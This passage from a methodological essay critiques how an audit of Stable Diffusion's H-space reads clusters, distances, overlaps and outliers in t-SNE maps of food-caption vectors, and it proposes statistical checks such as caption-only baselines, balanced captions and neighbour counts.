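| Agreement between seeds | whether the clusters depend on one starting noise |
| Same clustering on the caption text alone | whether the image network contributes anything |
| Success rate of the generation check | how reliably a cluster's average produces its feature |

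Agreement between seeds would be one of the easiest checks to add, and in 2024 Zeng and colleagues listed reducing the influence of the seed as future work. An auditor could use vectors from a second seed to check whether the captions about square plates still cluster together.

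## Does a large cluster show that a concept matters to the model?

Zeng and colleagues read the clusters of square and rectangular plates as a sign that the model places "a lot of importance on geometry".

"Importance" could mean three things: the concept is common in the captions, it accounts for much of the variation among the vectors, or it strongly changes the images. A concept can be important in one of these senses but not another. A word that appears in every caption is common but explains none of the differences between captions. Whether a face is male or female makes an obvious difference to a picture, but when Korada and colleagues divided H-space vectors into two clusters, the clusters didn't follow gender.

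### What the size of a cluster counts

Each point in the audit is a caption, so the size of a cluster is the number of captions with similar vectors. That number depends heavily on which captions the dataset's creators included. Food500-CAP has about 50 captions for each of its 494 dishes, so it is balanced by dish, but it is not balanced by region. Ma and colleagues classed 216 of the dishes as Western and 22 as Japanese, so there are about 10,800 Western captions and 1,100 Japanese ones. If the vectors grouped perfectly by region, the Western cluster would be nearly ten times as large as the Japanese one, even in a model that handled both cuisines equally well.

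When the points are pictures the model generated, a large cluster shows that the model often produces that kind of picture. Korada and colleagues group such pictures by their CLIP vectors, then reduce bias by steering the model until all groups are equally common. In a caption audit, however, the number of captions on each subject is fixed before the model runs.

### How often the captions mention plates

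Ma and colleagues told their annotators to describe containers but don't report how often the captions mention the shape of a plate. Unofficial copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, allow a rough estimate. They include *food 500 llm subset* and *food 500 llm*. Across four copies, Hugging Face displays about 400 captions in shuffled order:

| Plate described as | Captions out of about 400 | Estimate for all 24,700 |
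|---|---|---|
| White | 37 | 2,300 |
| Square | 8 | 490 |
| Oval | 7 | 430 |
| Round | 6 | 370 |
| Rectangular | 4 | 250 |

Some captions count twice, since a plate can be both white and square. The sample is small, so the true number of square plates could be from about 250 to 960. Even 250 is more than the average size of a food cluster, which is at most about 180 captions. It is also far more than HDBSCAN needs to form a cluster if the minimum cluster size is modest. A few hundred captions with the phrase "square white plate" could therefore form a cluster even if the model gives geometry no special weight.

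### What frequency doesn't explain

Frequency may not be the whole explanation, though. The captions mention oval and round plates about as often as square ones, and white plates more than four times as often, but white, oval and round plates aren't among the ten clusters that Zeng and colleagues named. They may be among the 127 or more clusters without a published name. If they aren't, something other than frequency makes square plates stand out.

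Square plates also appear with very different foods. One copy on Hugging Face lists captions by dish, and its first 100 captions cover ten dishes. Five of these captions mention a square plate, for abalone, fried tofu, almond biscuits and (twice) aligot, a French dish of mashed potato and cheese. The rate varies, since about 100 captions for three dishes in another Hugging Face copy mention no square plates.

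The strongest argument for Zeng and colleagues' reading is that captions for different dishes can end up in the same cluster. Every caption is supposed to name its dish, and only two or three of its roughly 19 words describe the plate. If captions about abalone and almond biscuits still form one dense group, the plate must outweigh much of the difference between them. So a cluster that spans many dishes shows that the representation separates square plates from other plates, at least by the distance the auditor used.

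The cluster of square plates doesn't show that geometry generally matters more than ingredients to the model. Purple cabbage also formed a cluster, and five of the ten named clusters follow the type of dish. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using maps to generate hypotheses, then testing them separately. One hypothesis worth testing is that plate shape matters to the model.

The model may draw a round white plate unless the caption specifies otherwise, which could explain why "square" stands out and "white" doesn't. "White" and "round" would then barely change the vector, while "square" would change it a lot. This is speculation, but if it is right, clusters would form around features that the model doesn't add by default, and its strongest defaults would form no cluster, contrary to the usual reading. An auditor could check by generating pictures from captions that don't describe the plate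 and counting the plates that are round and white.

### The caption-only baseline

An auditor can find out how much of a cluster comes from the wording alone by clustering the same captions with a text encoder that isn't part of the image generator. Only groupings that differ between the two clusterings can count as evidence about the generator.

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) describes a method that could serve as a baseline, although the paper used it to sort prompts. It turned each prompt into a vector with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose sentence encoder, and reduced the vectors to 16 dimensions with UMAP. It then ran HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 3 to produce very small groups. A language model gave each group a title of three words or fewer and was told not to add anything that wasn't in the list.

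For a fair comparison, the auditor should apply the same reduction and the same HDBSCAN settings to the text vectors and the H-space vectors. The overlap between an H-space cluster A and a text cluster B is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

the number of captions in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. If the square-plate cluster has 180 captions, a text cluster has 200, and they share 150, the overlap is 150/230, or 0.65. Most of the grouping would then already exist in the text. If the best match were only 0.05, the wording as this encoder represents it wouldn't explain the cluster.

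A low overlap could also result from the choice of sentence encoder. An encoder may sort captions mainly by dish and only slightly by plate, which would make square plates seem special to the generator even if another encoder would group them too. The auditor should therefore try several encoders, including the one inside Stable Diffusion. A cluster that appears with Stable Diffusion's encoder but not with the others comes from the generator's text encoder, not from the network that draws the picture. A high overlap means that the cluster is no evidence that the generator gives plate shape extra weight, but it doesn't show that the generator ignores plate shape.

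Reading the captions in the cluster would also help, because some captions in the collection use "square" to describe the food, as in "a square strawberry tart". Zeng and colleagues label the cluster "square dishes" on their map but describe it as square plates in the text. If it includes square tarts on round plates, its images share the word "square" in their captions or a square outline, rather than a square plate.

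### Measuring variation with balanced captions

The second meaning of importance has a standard measure. Suppose a share p of the captions mention a concept. Let μ₁ be the average vector of those captions, μ₀ the average vector of the rest, and V the average squared distance of all captions from their overall average. The concept then accounts for this share of the variation:

share = p(1 − p) ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / V

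For example, let V be 100 and the squared distance between the two averages be 50. If 2% of captions mention a square plate, the plate accounts for 0.02 × 0.98 × 50/100, or about 1% of the variation. If half of them did and the other numbers stayed the same, it would account for 12.5%. The plate's effect on the vectors is the same in both cases, so this measure also depends partly on how common the concept is.

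Clusters are a poor guide to how much of the variation a concept accounts for. HDBSCAN relies on gaps between groups to separate them, so a feature such as brightness could vary smoothly and account for much of the variation without producing a cluster. Forty captions with nearly identical wording could form a very clear cluster while accounting for almost none of the variation.

To compare plates with ingredients, an auditor needs captions in which every plate shape and ingredient is equally common and appears in the same combinations. Combining twenty dishes, five plate shapes, five main ingredients and five sentence patterns gives 2,500 captions, such as "a salad with tofu on a square plate". Each plate shape and each ingredient appears 500 times, and no plate shape goes with one cuisine more than another. Extracting the vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take about 46 minutes. If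 the vectors still differed more between plates than between ingredients, frequency in the captions couldn't be the reason.

Even then, the answer would depend on which options the auditor chose. Replacing beef with purple cabbage is a bigger change than replacing it with lamb, and a square plate differs more from a round one than an oval plate does. Changes of shape and changes of ingredient have no common unit, so "geometry matters more than ingredients" can be true only for the particular shapes and ingredients compared.

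The same captions can test the third meaning, the effect on the images. The auditor generates a picture from each caption and measures how much the picture changes when only the plate changes, and how much when only the ingredient changes. Zeng and colleagues check for effects by adding cluster averages to a picture, but they don't compare the sizes of those effects, so their check doesn't show whether plates or ingredients affect the images more.

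An auditor can use balanced captions to test the concepts that the open search finds. They can't replace the search, because the auditor has to know which concepts to vary.

### Could the square plates be an effect of layout?

The square-plate cluster may depend on how Zeng and colleagues measured distance. They compared flattened vectors, which favours features that change the same positions in the same way for every dish.

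The outline of a plate is such a feature. A round plate covers about 79% of the area of a square plate of the same width, and the other 21% is in the corners. If the plate is centred in the picture, switching from round to square replaces tablecloth with plate in the same four places, whatever the food is. Changing an ingredient affects the middle of the picture in ways that vary from dish to dish. The shared seed may strengthen the effect by putting plates in similar positions across pictures.

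Layout would also explain why rectangular plates form a separate cluster, since a long plate covers different parts of the image from a square one. Pots and takeout boxes have distinctive outlines too. The cluster of purple vegetables fits this explanation less well, because its images share a colour.

This explanation is an inference, and nobody is known to have tested it. Averaging the vectors over the 64 positions before clustering would test it. If the model represents straight edges and corners as such, the average still records that they are present, but not where they are. An auditor can also average in stages, combining blocks of positions into a 4 × 4 grid and then a 2 × 2 grid. A cluster that depends on layout should weaken as the grid gets coarser.

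A cluster based on layout would reflect a real feature of the picture, such as the outline of a plate. But its apparent importance would come partly from the decision to flatten the grid.

### Why the area on the map doesn't help

The area a cluster takes up on the map also doesn't show how varied its captions are, though a large area can make the cluster look important. *EmbedOR* (2025) tested this with three round groups of points whose standard deviations were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and both t-SNE and UMAP were insensitive to the difference. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, advise against using either method to compare the density of clusters, a mistake they found in published work. According to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, distortion in maps of biological cells makes some cell types look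 sparser or denser than they are.

This happens because both methods adapt to the local density, so the dots within a group end up about equally far apart whether the group was originally tight or loose. A cluster's area then depends mainly on how many dots, and therefore how many captions, it contains.

Two variants, den-SNE and densMAP, try to restore the differences in density. They compute a local radius for each point, the average squared distance to its neighbours weighted by affinity:

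R(i) = Σ_j p_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² / Σ_j p_ij

They compute the same quantity on the map and reward maps in which the two agree. For densMAP, the cost is

C = C_UMAP − w · Corr(log R_original, log R_map)

where w sets how much density counts, and den-SNE adds the same term to the cost of t-SNE. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021) explains the logarithms: volume grows as a power of the radius, so the logarithms of the two radii should lie on a straight line.

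In the *EmbedOR* test, densMAP did preserve the differences between the three groups. But it can still shrink such differences, because the correlation it optimises doesn't depend on scale, as *DR-SNE* (2026) points out. Suppose three captions have local radii of 1, 10 and 100 in the original space, and 1, 1.1 and 1.21 on the map. The correlation between the logarithms is 1, although the map has almost erased the differences. *ScaleMAP* (2026) also reports that the density term works against the forces that keep neighbours together, so densMAP scatters some points far from their true neighbours. An auditor could easily mistake these points for unusual captions.

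An auditor can measure how varied a cluster is without the t-SNE map by averaging the distances between its captions' full vectors and their mean, though near-duplicate captions can also make this average small.

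## Do distance and overlap show what the model treats as alike or confuses?

Zeng and colleagues read nearness on the map as similarity and overlap as likely confusion. This assumes that the map preserves the distances between vectors and that nearby vectors lead to similar pictures. The gender test gives some support for the second assumption, at least for different versions of one prompt, but the first is weaker than it looks.

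### Adding the same amount to every distance

The affinities that t-SNE computes depend on the differences between squared distances, not on their ratios. Take again a caption with two others around it, at squared distances 1 and 9, and a σ_i² of 4. The affinities are 0.731 and 0.269. If we add 100 to both squared distances, both values of the bell curve shrink by the same factor:

exp(−(d² + 100) / 8) = exp(−100/8) · exp(−d² / 8)

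The factor exp(−100/8) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities are still 0.731 and 0.269, and the same width still gives the chosen perplexity. But the farther caption, which was three times as far away as the nearer one, is now only 1.04 times as far (10.44 against 10.05).

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any n points there is another set of n points in which every squared distance is larger by the same amount, and that t-SNE treats the two sets identically. The second set may need up to n − 1 dimensions. H-space has 81,920 dimensions, which is enough for 24,700 captions because they need at most 24,699.

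Ordinary data can contain something close to such a shift. If every vector includes independent random variation in many dimensions, that variation adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two round groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the distances became almost equal, while the map still showed two clear groups. This is partly a strength of t-SNE, because the groups were real and the method ignored the noise around them. But a reader can't tell from the map whether the difference between two groups makes up most of the distance between their captions or a tiny part of it.

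Two of their theorems make this precise. They measure how well separated clusters are with the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the neighbouring cluster is about as close as the point's own.

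By Theorem 3, for any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points, and any fraction, however small, there is a second dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original score. At every perplexity, t-SNE has exactly the same possible final maps for both datasets. A map of data with a score of 0.6 could therefore also be a map of data with a score of 0.006.

Theorem 5 covers the opposite case, in which nearly identical data give different maps. Any two maps that t-SNE can produce with the same number of points can come from datasets whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. To demonstrate this, Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the distances slightly. They obtained strikingly different maps from squared distances that differed by no more than 1%.

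They also tested the idea on real data, a standard set of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers per cell. They shrank all the squared distances and added a constant, which made the distances almost equal but kept their order. This made the clusters far weaker, but the t-SNE map was nearly indistinguishable from the original map. UMAP moved some clusters, but its map also looked much the same.

None of this proves that the food map is misleading, because the theorems establish only that suitable datasets exist, not that caption vectors resemble them. But it does mean we can't use the gaps on the map to determine how different two clusters are. Every altered cell still had the same neighbours in the same order, so we can answer questions about which captions are neighbours more reliably than questions about how far apart two groups are.

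### A common misreading

Researchers often read distances off such maps. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the study of data through interactive pictures. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. The team sorted the uses into seven tasks and checked earlier evaluations to see which methods suit each one. t-SNE and UMAP suit finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not the other four tasks: comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters, and how well labelled classes separate. Researchers often used them for these four tasks anyway, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

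In interviews with 12 researchers who use these methods, three said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. Five found it hard to choose a final map because the result varied so much with the settings.

The review judges each paper mainly by its choice of method, because almost none reported their settings. This test is coarse, and careful initialization can improve a t-SNE map. Still, both of Zeng and colleagues' readings are tasks the review considers unsuitable for t-SNE. Interpreting nearness requires comparing distances between clusters, and interpreting overlap requires judging how well classes separate. The overlap reading is better founded, since Jeon and colleagues accept that t-SNE can show how much classes mix, although it exaggerates the distance between classes that don't.

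For distances, they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce all the distances at once, but this isn't a safe rule for every dataset. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) compared maps of twelve large datasets. PCA preserved the overall layout clearly better than t-SNE on seven of them, t-SNE did better on one (Instacart), and the difference on the other four was too small to say which was better. When de Bodt and colleagues mapped their Wikipedia paragraphs, PCA and especially MDS produced a blur because the original distances were nearly all alike.

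### The defence of the maps

Some of the people who know t-SNE's faults best still defend it. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, concede that with a random start the relative position of the clusters is "almost arbitrary". They illustrate this with 15 artificial groups of points, arranged in three larger families:

| Share or correlation preserved on the map | t-SNE, random start | PCA |
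|---|---|---|
| Each point's 10 nearest neighbours | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Each group's 4 nearest groups | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Rank order of distances between points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Starting t-SNE from PCA markedly improved the lower two figures and left the top one unchanged. Kobak and Berens also recommend combining the usual perplexity of 30 with a second one equal to 1% of the number of points, and taking larger steps. On 23,822 mouse brain cells, ordinary t-SNE interspersed the islands of three main cell classes. The full recipe preserved neighbours, nearby groups and overall distances well, but took two minutes instead of thirty seconds.

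The food collection is almost the same size, so an auditor could use the same procedure with perplexities of 30 and 247. It may work less well there, since PCA initialization probably helps less with captions than with cells.

*The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) calls t-SNE and UMAP maps "counter-productive" for exploring biological data. Chari and Pachter built a method that forces cells into any chosen outline, and found that an elephant-shaped map preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better.

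Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result and then tested something the distance scores leave out, which is how well a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map predict its type. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time with PCA and the elephant. Most of the type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured maps that show clusters, so they repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

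Lause and colleagues clearly make the stronger argument about the elephant, but another of their figures matters more for the soups. On every map, fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were among its ten nearest in the original data. The neighbours came from the right area but were mostly different cells. A map this reliable can separate soups from salads, but it is a poor way to judge how thoroughly two chicken soups mix when each has only about 50 dots.

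Both sides accept that the maps distort distances. Lause and colleagues argue for using maps to form hypotheses, which is what an auditor without a list of biases needs, and want any finding checked in the full data. De Bodt and colleagues give an example from their own work, in which a map of research abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers that nobody had been looking for.

### Measuring distance without a map

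An auditor who wants to know whether noodles are closer to soups than salads are doesn't need a map. The original vectors are available, and the auditor can average them for each group. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average vectors of groups A and B, and let V_A and V_B be the average squared distance of each group's captions from their own average. Then

average squared distance between a caption in A and one in B = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + V_A + V_B

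The variation within the groups acts much like the constant in the additive shift. Suppose V is 100 for every group, and the squared distance from the soups' average is 4 to the noodles' average and 16 to the salads' average. The salads' average is then twice as far from the soups' average as the noodles' average is. But the typical squared distance from a soup caption is 204 to a noodle caption and 216 to a salad caption, so the salad caption is only about 3% farther away.

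Sampling error tends to increase the measured distance between the averages of small groups. With 50 captions in each group and V = 100, it adds about 100/50 + 100/50 = 4 to the squared distance, as much as the real difference between soups and noodles in this example. The auditor can estimate this amount and subtract it.

A computer can quickly compare all 121,771 pairs of the 494 dishes in the food collection. An auditor who also wants a map can apply MDS to only the average for each dish, as Kobak and Berens did for 133 types of brain cell. This map leaves out the variation within each dish, and the auditor can check how many of each dish's nearest neighbors it preserves.

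These distances would still measure similarity between vectors, which may differ from similarity between pictures. Because the audit uses flattened vectors, soups and noodles could be close simply because both come in round bowls in the middle of the frame. To test whether dishes that are close in H-space also look alike, an auditor could generate images for a few dozen pairs of dishes, ask people to rate how alike each pair looks, and correlate the ratings with the distances.

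### Are Asian and Western soups apart?

The Asian soups tend to lie near the top of the soup map and the Western soups near the bottom, but "top" and "bottom" have no fixed meaning on a t-SNE map. t-SNE's objective depends only on the distances between the dots, so turning the map upside down or mirroring it gives an equally good map. De Bodt and colleagues advise leaving the labels off the axes for this reason. The soups' positions show at most that the two groups tend to lie on different sides.

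A gap between two groups on a map may not exist in the original data. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, a randomly initialized UMAP map put one type of immune cell on opposite sides of a large cluster. In the original data, many of these cells were neighbours of cells across the gap.

A better test of the Asian–Western divide is to train a classifier on the original vectors and see whether it can predict the region of soups it wasn't trained on. Suppose the auditor has ten Asian and ten Western soups, with 50 captions each. A simple classifier separates groups with a flat boundary. With 81,920 numbers per caption and only 1,000 captions, it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with random labels. Success on the training captions is therefore not evidence that the model represents Asian and Western soups differently.

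The auditor also has to hold out whole dishes, not single captions. If 40 captions for miso soup are in the training set and 10 are in the test set, the classifier can succeed by recognising miso soup. The auditor can avoid this by leaving out one Asian and one Western soup at a time and training on the other 18. Random guessing would be right half the time.

To judge the result, the auditor can repeat the whole procedure many times, each time randomly reassigning the labels "Asian" and "Western" among the 20 dishes. If the classifier labels 80% of the captions correctly with the true labels, and only 1 in 100 random assignments does as well, then the vectors very probably contain information that separates the regions. Having 1,000 captions doesn't justify more certainty than this, because they describe only 20 independent dishes.

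A classifier's success would not show whether region is an important division, because the classifier can pick out a minor direction that has almost no effect on which soups are close together. It may also rely on coconut milk or the shape of the bowl. If vectors from a text encoder do equally well on the same test, the result is not evidence of a cultural pattern that arises in the image network.

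### When labels overlap because they should

The overlap between "chicken soup" and "chicken noodle soup" doesn't have to mean the model confuses them, because chicken noodle soup is a kind of chicken soup and a picture of it satisfies either prompt. It would be stranger if a model separated the two names completely.

Zeng and colleagues take overlaps between clusters to reflect latent biases. That may be right for labels that exclude each other, such as two soups made from different vegetables, but it doesn't follow when one label includes the other. *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food* (2024) calculated the distances between clusters for different cuisines and found "Chinese cuisine" very close to "Asian cuisine". Since Chinese food is Asian food, an accurate representation should place them close together. The result would be interesting only if the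 clusters for, say, Indian or Thai food were much farther from "Asian cuisine", which would suggest that the model treats Chinese food as the standard case.

Clear separation on the map doesn't prove that two groups are distinct either. De Bodt and colleagues note that on t-SNE and UMAP maps of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. Captions for dishes that combine two traditions could likewise appear inside one cluster, with no sign on the map that they are mixed.

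### Counting neighbours with another label

Overlap needs a number, and the number should come from the full vectors. For each caption labelled A, find its k nearest neighbours among all the captions labelled A or B, and count how many have label B. The overlap of A with B is the average share:

O(A→B) = (number of neighbours labelled B) / (k × number of captions labelled A)

Suppose four captions for "chicken soup" lie on a line at 0, 4, 8 and 12, three for "chicken noodle soup" lie at 5.9, 6 and 6.1, and k is 2. The chicken soup captions at 4 and 8 each have two noodle soup captions as their nearest neighbours, and those at 0 and 12 each have one. So 6 of the chicken soup captions' 8 neighbours are noodle soup captions, and O(chicken→noodle) is 0.75. The noodle soup captions have only each other as neighbours, so O(noodle→chicken) is 0.

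The two directions differ because the noodle soups form a tight group inside a broad one. This pattern suggests a special case within a general category. If the model barely distinguishes two labels, the values should be high in both directions. You can't tell these cases apart by colouring dots on a map and looking for overlap, especially as t-SNE evens out differences in density.

To tell whether an overlap of 0.5 is high or low, we need to know what complete mixing would give. If each label has 50 captions and the two are completely mixed, each caption has 50 captions of the other label among the remaining 99, so the expected share of neighbours with the other label is 50/99, or 0.51. With k = 10, the 50 captions of one label have 500 neighbours. If 230 of those neighbours carry the other label, the overlap is 0.46, which is 91% of complete mixing. If only 15 do, the overlap is 0.03 and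 the labels are almost separate.

The measure also has weaknesses. Bergam and colleagues show that in high dimensions a single point at the average of all the others can be the nearest neighbour of most of them. A bland caption about a bowl of soup might be such a point and inflate the overlap of every soup near it, so the auditor should check whether a few captions appear in a large share of the neighbour lists. The count also doesn't measure how much nearer the neighbours are than everything else, so it would give identical results for the blood cells and their altered copy, whose neighbours are in the same order. The auditor should therefore use it alongside the distance between averages, not as a replacement.

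The captions may account for much of the overlap. "Chicken soup" and "chicken noodle soup" have most of their words in common, and a photograph filed under chicken soup may contain noodles, which its caption would mention. The auditor should therefore compute the same share from text vectors as a baseline.

### Testing for confusion in the pictures

A model confuses two dishes if a prompt for one often produces a picture of the other. Their vectors can overlap without this happening, because H-space doesn't fully determine the picture. Two soups could have nearly the same H-space vector and still look different if another part of the network adds noodles to one of them. Pictures of the same dish can also have different vectors because their layouts differ.

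To test directly whether the model confuses certain soups, an auditor could generate 100 pictures for each soup with different seeds, shuffle them, and ask people who don't know the prompts to name what they see. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) worked at a similar scale, generating 100 portraits for each of nine occupations with each of two models, DALL-E 3 and SDXL. An automatic system sorted the 1,800 pictures, and 54 people checked the findings.

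A vision model can replace the people if it does the task well enough. CLIP's 96% accuracy at telling men from women doesn't guarantee that it can tell one soup from another. CLIP may also share errors with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. If that encoder barely distinguishes two dish names, both models may confuse the dishes in the same way. A vision model from a different family would be safer.

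Judges also misidentify real food, so the auditor can mix the food collection's original photographs in with the generated pictures. Suppose judges call 20% of the real photographs of chicken noodle soup "chicken soup", and 25% of 100 generated ones. With samples of this size, a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. In that case, the apparent confusion would come from the judges or the labels.

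For nested labels such as "chicken soup" and "chicken noodle soup", judges should say whether the picture contains noodles rather than choose a name, because both names can be correct. If 40 of 100 pictures for "chicken noodle soup" have no noodles, the model is failing to draw what the prompt asked for. If 90 of 100 pictures for "chicken soup" have noodles, the model has made no mistake, but it is systematically adding a detail the prompt left open. This is the same kind of bias as the red roses, and an auditor who asked only about confusion would miss it.

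One pair of soups can't show whether overlap predicts confusion in general. To test that, an auditor needs perhaps 30 pairs of dishes with high overlap and 30 with low overlap, leaving out nested labels. Judges looking at real photographs should find the dishes within each pair equally hard to tell apart in both sets, since dishes that look alike will tend to have similar vectors and get mixed up anyway. At 50 pictures per dish, the test takes at most 6,000 pictures. If prompts from the high-overlap pairs produce the wrong dish clearly more often than prompts from the low-overlap pairs, overlap is a useful warning sign. If they don't, the auditor can stop using overlap this way and check the pictures directly.

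## What do outliers reveal?

Zeng and colleagues read outliers within a cluster as edge cases or mixtures of concepts. They don't define an outlier, and in their audit the word could mean any of three things:

- a dot that stands apart from the others on the t-SNE map;
- a noise point, which HDBSCAN assigns to no cluster;
- a caption with a high outlier score, which HDBSCAN can compute for every caption, whether or not the caption is in a cluster.

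A caption can be an outlier in one of these senses and not in another. Most points can be noise, as they were for the handwritten digits in 50 dimensions. A noise point can't be an outlier "within a cluster", since it belongs to none.

### HDBSCAN's outlier score

The score is called GLOSH (Global-Local Outlier Scores from Hierarchies). It compares the density at which a point drops out with the highest density that its surroundings reach:

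GLOSH(x) = 1 − λ(x) / λ_max

λ is again 1/distance. λ(x) is the value of λ at which x drops out of the last cluster it belonged to, and λ_max is the highest value at which that cluster, or any cluster inside it, still exists. A score of 0 means that x lasts as long as the densest part of its cluster. Scores close to 1 indicate outliers, as Piekenbrock notes in *glosh*, the documentation of the R version.

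In the seven-point example, point 30 drops out of the full cluster at λ = 1/19. The two groups inside that cluster last until λ = 1/2. Point 30 therefore scores 1 − (1/19)/(1/2), or about 0.89, and the other six points score 0.

Software may calculate the score differently. A user of the Python package hdbscan argues in a GitHub report that the package counts only the end of the parent cluster and ignores the clusters inside it. Nobody confirms this in the report, but if the user is right, point 30 would score only 1 − (1/19)/(1/8), or 0.58. PyOD, a collection of outlier-detection tools, doesn't use GLOSH. According to Gao, in *Source code for pyod.models.hdbscan*, its score is one minus the strength of a point's membership in its cluster. Noise points have a strength of 0, so they all get the maximum score and an auditor can't use it to rank them.

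GLOSH can pick out a point that is unusual for its neighbourhood but not for the dataset as a whole, as hdbscan's *Outlier Detection* explains. This suits a search for edge cases, but it also makes the score depend on the density of the tightest group nearby. The 50 soup captions, for example, include two sets of six near-duplicates, which hold together until λ = 20. An ordinary soup caption that drops out at λ = 1.5 therefore scores 1 − 1.5/20, or 0.93, which is higher than point 30's score. If the cluster had no near-duplicates and ended at λ = 2, the same caption would score 0.25.

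High dimensions have the opposite effect. If every link in the tree is between 400 and 410 long, no caption can score more than 1 − 400/410, or about 0.02. A fixed cut-off such as 0.9 is therefore of little use, and an auditor has to rank the captions and decide how many to read. hdbscan's example takes the top 10%, which would be 2,470 food captions.

The ranking also depends on minimum samples. *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN\* Outlier Profiles* (Ghosh, Naldi and colleagues, 2024) tested values from 2 to 100 on banana-shaped clusters with added outliers. Some outliers lay far from all other points, some just outside a cluster, and some in small clumps of their own. At low values, several outliers scored lower than ordinary points. The ranking settled as the value rose, but at still higher values some of the outliers just outside a cluster again scored lower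 than ordinary points. An edge case between two kinds of dish is likely to be this kind of outlier, so the captions an auditor most wants to find are also the most sensitive to the setting.

### Why t-SNE pulls outliers in

Bergam and colleagues prove that no t-SNE map can show an extreme outlier. Their outlier number is the distance from one dot to an imaginary rubber band stretched around all the others, divided by the largest distance between any two of those other dots, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. If the other dots span 100 units and the lone dot is 20 units outside the band, the outlier number is 0.2.

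Theorem 9 limits the outlier number of any map on which t-SNE can settle to about 3.27, plus an amount that vanishes as the number of points grows. The limit holds for any data and any perplexity. It would still allow an obvious outlier, with a dot three diameters away from the rest, but the map couldn't show whether the caption was three diameters away in the original space or three thousand. The experimental results are more worrying, because the outlier number on the maps seldom exceeded 0.2 and some outliers ended up inside the band.

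The reason is that a caption's affinities add up to at least 1/(2n), however isolated it is, and t-SNE adjusts the map to approximate that total. For 24,700 captions, the minimum is about 0.00002. But the affinity between dots on the map falls with the square of the distance. If a dot's distance to its nearest neighbour is ten times the diameter of the rest of the map, its affinities add up to at most about 0.0000004, a fiftieth of the minimum. t-SNE therefore pulls the dot back towards the rest.

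A caption that is odd in only one respect is especially easy to miss. Suppose its vector is that of an ordinary soup caption plus a large component in a direction in which no other caption varies. That component adds the same amount to the squared straight-line distance from this caption to every other one. Adding a constant doesn't change how t-SNE divides the caption's affinity among its neighbours, so the caption is still pulled towards the soups, even though the other captions' affinities for it are almost zero.

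Bergam and colleagues found this kind of absorption in real data. They took 5,050 records, each described by 30 numbers, from a dataset of financial transactions. Fifty were fraudulent, and all fifty lay outside the range of the regular records. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the regular ones.

A test on news articles is closer to a caption audit because it used vectors computed from text. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC articles on five topics and added 1,100 artificial outliers, each 0.8 to 1 diameters away from the articles. The t-SNE map showed the five topics as clearly as before and absorbed the outliers into the overall structure. t-SNE often puts outliers at the edge of a cluster, whereas UMAP tends to put them deep inside, where an auditor is even less likely to notice them.

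PCA can miss outlying captions, because it shows an outlier only if the outlier stands apart in the first two principal components. Those components may capture very little of the variation, as they did for the Wikipedia paragraphs. An auditor should look for outliers in the full vectors, with GLOSH or, more simply, by ranking captions by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour.

### Do people find outliers better with t-SNE?

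Jeon and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They recommend t-SNE and UMAP for finding outliers and cite a user study as evidence that both do this better than PCA.

That study, *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), showed 60 people maps of eight datasets made with twelve methods. In the relevant task, one dot was red and participants drew a loop around the cluster it belonged to. The researchers chose difficult dots, close to the boundary of their cluster in the original data. On average, 85.8% of the dots inside the loop belonged to the right cluster with UMAP and 85.1% with t-SNE, significantly more than with PCA or any other linear method.

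This is good evidence that t-SNE keeps borderline points with their own group, but weak evidence about outliers, because the task had none. The correct answers came from class labels, so every red dot belonged to some cluster. A method that pulled outliers into the nearest cluster would not have scored worse for it. Xia and colleagues also chose datasets whose clusters at least one method could separate visually, and had other participants select the best perplexity for each dataset after telling them the number and sizes of the classes. An auditor searching for unspecified biases doesn't have that information.

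Jeon and colleagues distinguish between identifying points and measuring their distances, which partly resolves the conflict. t-SNE largely treats two points as either neighbours or not, so its map can help a reader decide whether a point belongs to a group. But the map can't show how far away an outsider is, which is the subject of Theorem 9. The distinction also doesn't explain the result on the fraud data, where t-SNE failed to show that the frauds were outsiders at all. Dots that stand apart on the map are worth investigating, but the captions may contain outliers even if no dots stand apart.

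### Does an outlier mix two concepts?

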